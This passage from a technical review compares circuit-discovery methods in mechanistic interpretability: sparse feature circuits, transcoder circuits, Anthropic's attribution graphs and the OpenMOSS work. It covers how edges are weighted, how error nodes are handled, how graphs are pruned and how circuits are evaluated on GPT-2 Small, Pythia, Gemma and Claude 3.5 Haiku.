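More recent work supports the broader claim that the name order changes what passes through the same heads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for both orders and 15 different wordings. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits form two clean clusters, one for each order, with no clear grouping by wording. The signals that name mover head 9.9 receives in the two clusters have negative cosine similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions. This makes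 it unlikely that the contrast between the two OpenMOSS prompts was a quirk of their wording. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) also keeps the two orders apart, but because its method needs the parts of the sentence to be in the same order in every prompt.

None of this tests the centred entity features. A natural first test would use a prompt with another important name before Mary, like the one with Anna. If the last token attends to centred entities, the name mover heads should divide their attention between Anna and Mary, and ablating the feature at either name should shift attention to the other.

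## Comparison with sparse feature circuits and transcoder circuits

While OpenMOSS was tracing GPT-2 Small, other groups were also building circuits from dictionary features. Two of their methods appeared in 2024, and Anthropic's attribution graphs followed in 2025. The groups had much the same aim as Ge and colleagues, but differed on whether to trace the model itself or a more readable substitute, and on how to check the result.

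### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) keep the original model and describe its activations with ordinary SAEs. They trained SAEs for the embeddings, attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, and used public ones for Gemma-2-2B. The nodes are the features and reconstruction errors at each token, so the graph still computes exactly what the model does.

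To measure a node's importance, they use pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric $m$ such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when $a$ takes its value from the other prompt:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}) .$$

This is activation patching, which would take too long to repeat for every feature. Instead of attribution patching, Marks and colleagues mostly use integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten points between the two values:

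$$\mathrm{IE}(a) \approx (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\frac{k}{10} a_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \frac{k}{10}) a_{\text{patch}}} .$$

The ReLU neuron from the fixed-gate approximation shows why this helps. One feature adds 3 to its input and another subtracts 1, so the output is 2, and removing the first feature lowers it to 0. The gradient at the recorded value predicts a fall of 3. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over ten values of the first feature's contribution: 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The neuron is on at six of them, so the estimated fall is $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$, much closer to the true fall of 2.

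Marks and colleagues found attribution patching accurate for most nodes, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients did much better there but takes more compute, because nodes that feed into each other need separate passes.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" averages its estimates of each node's effect over a dataset and keeps the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value, then does the same for edges. Using the absolute value keeps inhibitors, which hierarchical attribution drops.

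They test a circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value and running the model. If $m(C)$ is the resulting average metric, $m(M)$ the full model's and $m(\varnothing)$ the metric with every node averaged, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the model. Completeness is the same score computed for what remains after the circuit is ablated, and it should be close to 0.

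On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, feature circuits with about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and ones with about 500 nodes accounted for most of Gemma-2-2B's. Neuron circuits needed around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. Ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit eliminated the performance, while eliminating it with neurons meant ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

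These scores cover only the last two thirds of each circuit. Marks and colleagues left out the first third because early features respond to particular words, and the test prompts used different words from the prompts that produced the circuit. The circuits they interpreted by hand were also much less faithful. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees", where the verb must agree with "girls", they chose a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia and one of 223 in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. In both, some features detect whether the main subject is plural and promote matching verbs, while others detect where the relative clause ends and help carry the information about the subject past the clause.

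### Transcoder circuits

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky and colleagues replace each MLP with a transcoder to avoid gradients that change with the input. Each edge is then an activation times a fixed weight, as in the graphs of Ge and colleagues.

To find a circuit, they start from one feature and list the $k$ earlier features and attention heads that contribute most to it. They then list the main contributors to each of those and keep only the $k$ most important paths. They repeat this until the paths reach a chosen length, then merge them into a graph. Like Ge and colleagues, they hold attention patterns fixed, but they don't go on to explain those patterns.

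*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* includes a series of blind case studies. The researchers picked random features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small (counting from 0) and tried to work out what each one represented without reading any text that activated it. They traced one feature back to semicolon features at the same token and, at earlier tokens, to a feature for years such as 1973, one for surnames and one for an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations, and the text that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

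This is good evidence that a trace can be informative, because a misleading one would probably have led to a wrong guess. However, features in the first MLP often correspond to single tokens, so knowing which are active is close to reading the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore did not allow themselves to use that information in six of the studies.

They also traced the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". The most important paths ran through head 9.1 to features in MLP 10, as an earlier neuron-level study had suggested. Across 100 such prompts, the MLP 10 features that varied most received their strongest fixed connections through head 9.1 from features for two-digit numbers. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because only 100 of GPT-2's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

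### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* extends the transcoder approach with cross-layer transcoders. A feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The reconstruction of MLP $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'} ,$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. The purpose is to shorten the graph. On a prompt that compares Zagreb and Croatia with Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1.

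Ameisen and colleagues trained these dictionaries for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, they hold attention patterns and normalisation fixed and add the reconstruction errors back as constants. This "local replacement model" exactly reproduces the original model's output on that prompt. Its graph has nodes for features, token embeddings, errors and output logits. The value of an edge from a feature is the feature's activation multiplied by the total weight of all linear routes from it to the target, including routes through attention heads.

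To prune the graph, they replace each edge with its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the strength of all paths between every pair of nodes is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

This gives each node's total influence on the logits. They keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence, and then prune edges in a similar way. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

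Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for this method that works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They chose transcoder circuits over the SAE circuits of Marks and colleagues because transcoder circuits have more accurate edges. They describe gradient-based estimates as faster but lower in quality.

### The four methods side by side

| | Marks and colleagues | Dunefsky and colleagues | Ge and colleagues | *Circuit Tracing* |
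|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | SAE features and errors | Transcoder features and attention heads | Attention SAE and transcoder features, embeddings | Cross-layer transcoder features, embeddings, errors, logits |
| Edge weights | Estimated effect on the metric | Activation times a fixed weight | Activation times a fixed weight | Activation times a fixed weight, summed over routes |
| MLP | Original, with gradients | One transcoder per layer | One transcoder per layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
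| Attention | Can respond to a patch | Fixed | Fixed, with scores explained separately | Fixed |
| Errors | Nodes | Not in the graph | Removed before pruning | Nodes |
| Pruning | Absolute effect above a threshold | Top $k$ paths at each step | Signed score above a threshold, during the backward pass | Share of total influence |
| Evaluation | Ablating the circuit or everything else | Blind case studies, ablation in one layer | Sum of leaf scores | Influence shares, perturbing features |

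For the three transcoder methods, the fixed weight also includes the recorded attention weight when the edge passes through a head.

### Exact contributions and real effects

Ge and colleagues criticise Marks and colleagues for relying on a linear approximation, and their own method does avoid one. But Marks and colleagues estimate what would happen in the original model, whereas Ge and colleagues calculate exactly how activations add up in a model whose MLPs they have replaced.

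The difference matters because a transcoder can compute the right output from the wrong features. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ are always active together in the training text, with equal strength, and the MLP reads only $a$. A transcoder that reads only $b$ would reconstruct the output perfectly on that text. The graph would have an edge from $b$ with an exact contribution, yet removing $b$ from the original model would not change the MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and add that even a dictionary with no error on its training data could behave differently on other inputs.

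They also measured how much the problem matters by ablating every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and recording the effect on later features in the original model. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted, which is good enough for choosing features to test but not for predicting each effect accurately.

In a broader test, they perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. Short paths in the graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

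Even these tests are somewhat lenient. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns fixed in the original model too, so the perturbations could not change where heads attend. They also point out that a perturbation test with fixed attention will almost always confirm a direct edge, because the edge and the test use the same linear weights. The test is more informative when it checks whether the effect continues to a third feature or to the output. Such an ablation would add little to Ge and colleagues' one-step bracket circuit, but it could seriously test their longer circuit for indirect object identification.

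Fixed weights can also mislead when researchers use them without a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found many large weights between features that never activate together, even among the largest positive weights. These weights probably result from interference between features that share a residual stream, and have no effect on real text. To filter them out, the team multiplied each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together. This made the connections easier to interpret, but made their ranking depend heavily on the activation data. It's also likely to miss inhibition, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time. The edge invariance that Ge and colleagues describe is therefore less useful than it sounds, because a weight can stay the same on every input without being relevant to any of them.

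### How well full replacements match

A stricter check is to replace every MLP at once, leave out the errors and see whether the model still predicts the same token. With attention running normally, the 18-layer model's largest cross-layer transcoder (10 million features) matched the original's top prediction about 50% of the time.

Ameisen and colleagues measured this figure only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Adding easy tokens would probably raise the agreement, while adding tokens the model gets wrong might lower it. But the errors of individual layers do add up, since the dictionary's average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%.

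Transcoders trained separately for each layer, like those of Ge and colleagues, did worse than cross-layer ones in the same comparison. This adds to the doubt about using all twelve skip SAEs at once, although the comparison used a different model and dictionaries and so doesn't give a figure for GPT-2 Small. Ge and colleagues also use dictionaries for the attention outputs, which would add further errors.

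The exact match of the local replacement model is much weaker evidence. Any dictionary, even a poor one, would give an exact match, because the error terms add back whatever the dictionary misses.

### Removing errors or keeping them

Removing the error nodes, as Ge and colleagues do, makes the circuit easier to read but hides how much of the target came from the errors and where they entered. A low leaf sum could mean that the threshold was too strict or that the dictionaries missed something important. Adding up the scores of the error leaves before removing them could distinguish between these explanations and would need only one backward pass.

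In one example graph from *Circuit Tracing*, only 37% of the influence on the output came from the tokens with ordinary transcoders, and the other 63% came from error nodes. With cross-layer transcoders, the tokens' share was 61%. These shares ignore whether an influence is positive or negative, so they aren't shares of a logit, but they suggest that a graph without error nodes can omit most of the influence on the output.

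Keeping the errors lets the contributions add up to the total and shows which parts of the graph to distrust. But an error in an attribution graph has no incoming edges, so a path traced backwards ends when it reaches one. When Ameisen and colleagues traced why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an oddly capitalised request to write malware, almost all the nodes at the garbled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features.

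An error node can also make a circuit look simpler than it is, because it counts as one node, like a feature, but contains a whole vector of unexplained information. Marks and colleagues recognise that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they also tested circuits without errors. Removing the residual stream's errors severely damaged performance and limited how well any circuit could do, while removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm.

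That second result seems to favour Ge and colleagues, who have dictionaries on just those outputs and trace without residual-stream features, but it may not apply to their graph. Marks and colleagues kept the residual stream's errors in that test, and these may have preserved much of the information that the other errors had carried. Ge and colleagues' graph leaves these errors out. Dunefsky and colleagues' graphs leave out errors too, and they list the lost information as a limitation.

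### Leaf sums and ablation

Ge and colleagues prefer to evaluate a circuit by its leaf sum because backup behaviour can distort ablation results. Ameisen and colleagues similarly note that several mechanisms often contribute in parallel, and that one of them can be worth finding even if the model could work without it. They also cite Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to small changes in the ablation method. A leaf sum can be computed without choosing an ablation method.

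The argument about backup is strongest against removing one component at a time, and weaker against the tests that Marks and colleagues used. When they measure faithfulness, they set everything outside the circuit to its average, so a backup feature outside the circuit can't respond. When they measure completeness, the rest of the model can compensate, so backup could make a good circuit look incomplete. But on subject-verb agreement, ablating a few features eliminated the model's performance, so backup evidently didn't preserve it.

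The advantage of ablation is that it can show a circuit to be wrong. A leaf sum adds up contributions that the transcoders have already defined, so in the example with $a$ and $b$ it would count $b$'s contribution in full, even though the original MLP does not use $b$. Only a change to the original model could reveal this error. Ablation also matters to anyone who wants to alter a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues, for instance, made a classifier of professions stop relying on gender by ablating the features that a person judged irrelevant to the job.

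The sensible order is to trace first and then intervene, as Ameisen and colleagues do. To change the output noticeably, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values rather than simply remove them. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

### Comparing the pruning rules

Hierarchical attribution takes the least compute to score a whole graph for one target, since it needs only one backward pass. An attribution graph needs a backward pass for each target node, although Ameisen and colleagues sometimes save time by starting at the output and following only the most influential nodes.

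Their influence measure also works in two cases that hierarchical attribution handles poorly. One is the earlier example of a leaf that contributes 10 to the target through ten intermediate features, each with a score of 1. The measure gives the leaf an influence of 1 and each feature 0.1, for a total of 2. Keeping 80% of that total retains the leaf and six of the features.

The other case is inhibition. In the earlier graph with five nodes and a target, $x_3$ contributed 4 and $x_4$ contributed −3 through the same intermediate feature. The influence measure uses absolute values, so it ranks $x_4$ (0.07) just behind $x_3$ (0.10). But influence is only a relative share. Unlike an attribution score, it doesn't show how much a feature adds to the logit or whether the feature raises or lowers it.

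Dunefsky and colleagues' search scores each path separately. Without competing paths, it would keep some of the ten paths from the widely connected leaf, but a single path worth 1.5 from another leaf would outrank each of them.

These examples show how the pruning rules can differ, but not which one works best on a real model. Ge and colleagues' test on 20 prompts doesn't settle this. They cite Marks and colleagues as an example of standard pruning, but their baseline doesn't test the full method, which uses pairs of prompts, ordinary SAEs and absolute effects. The other papers mainly compare types of features, or features with neurons, rather than pruning rules. A fair test would apply every pruning rule to the same dictionaries and prompts, then ablate whatever each rule leaves out.

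### Explaining attention

Ge and colleagues' method has a clear advantage over the early attribution graphs when the interesting part of a computation is where a head attends. In Ameisen and colleagues' example, the model continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show why the model attended to it. They concede that older methods could explain such cases, so theirs "might even be seen as a kind of regression". Ge and colleagues' trace of "WebM" does show why the model attended where it did.

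The same gap appears in less familiar tasks. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)". It doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. Interventions showed that features marking the correct answer are crucial, apparently because they affect attention.

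Ameisen and colleagues suggest splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, as the OpenMOSS papers do, but warn that the number of pairs grows quadratically and that one function may be spread over several heads. OpenMOSS's Complete Replacement Models are a later attempt to deal with both problems.

### A negative result on GPT-2 Small

In a LessWrong post, David reported an unsuccessful attempt to explain GPT-2 Small with the gradient-based method of Marks and colleagues. The aim was to fully explain an ordinary prediction, clearly enough to write the explanation as pseudocode. David scored each SAE feature by its activation times the gradient of the loss, kept the features with the largest scores in each part of each layer, and estimated the edges between them.

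The post lists the most important feature just before the output for each of five prompts. This feature promoted the model's top prediction in only two cases: the closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". Even in those cases, the features feeding into it were mostly unclear. David concludes that explanations from SAEs at separate layers can't be joined into a full circuit, and that cross-layer transcoders are probably necessary.

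The result is a useful warning that a graph of individually interpretable features may still not explain much, but it's weak evidence against the method because the project tested only five prompts and used a strict standard. For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted surnames that go with Michael, which is clearly relevant although it doesn't single out Jordan. The project also analysed single prompts, whereas Marks and colleagues found their agreement circuits using pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, which cancels much of what the prompts share.

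The project also didn't test the proposed remedy. Anthropic's graphs cross layers, but they also differ from David's in using transcoders and far larger dictionaries, and in describing other models. Ge and colleagues' skip SAEs would make a good intermediate test, since they work on GPT-2 Small and each belongs to a single layer. If they explained the five prompts, crossing layers wouldn't be essential.

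### Credit for the OpenMOSS work

Later researchers have credited OpenMOSS, but more often for similar work than as a source. Ameisen and colleagues say the work most similar to theirs is by Dunefsky and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues at OpenMOSS, because both groups used transcoders to build a graph for each prompt and also studied weights that don't depend on the prompt. They say their own method differs by using cross-layer features, a more global pruning algorithm, error nodes and better visualisation. However, they credit the core logic of their graph construction to Dunefsky and colleagues alone.

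Dunefsky and colleagues mention "He et al.", presumably the Othello-GPT paper, among methods that connect SAEs to circuit analysis. They don't mention Ge and colleagues in their discussion of related work, and Ge and colleagues don't mention them in theirs. Hanna and colleagues credit Dunefsky and colleagues with per-layer transcoders and Ameisen and colleagues with the tracing algorithm.

By 2026, replacing parts of a model to trace it had become an established approach. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, has a separate section on circuit discovery with replacement models. Its introduction cites Anthropic's paper as an example of finding circuits in large language models.
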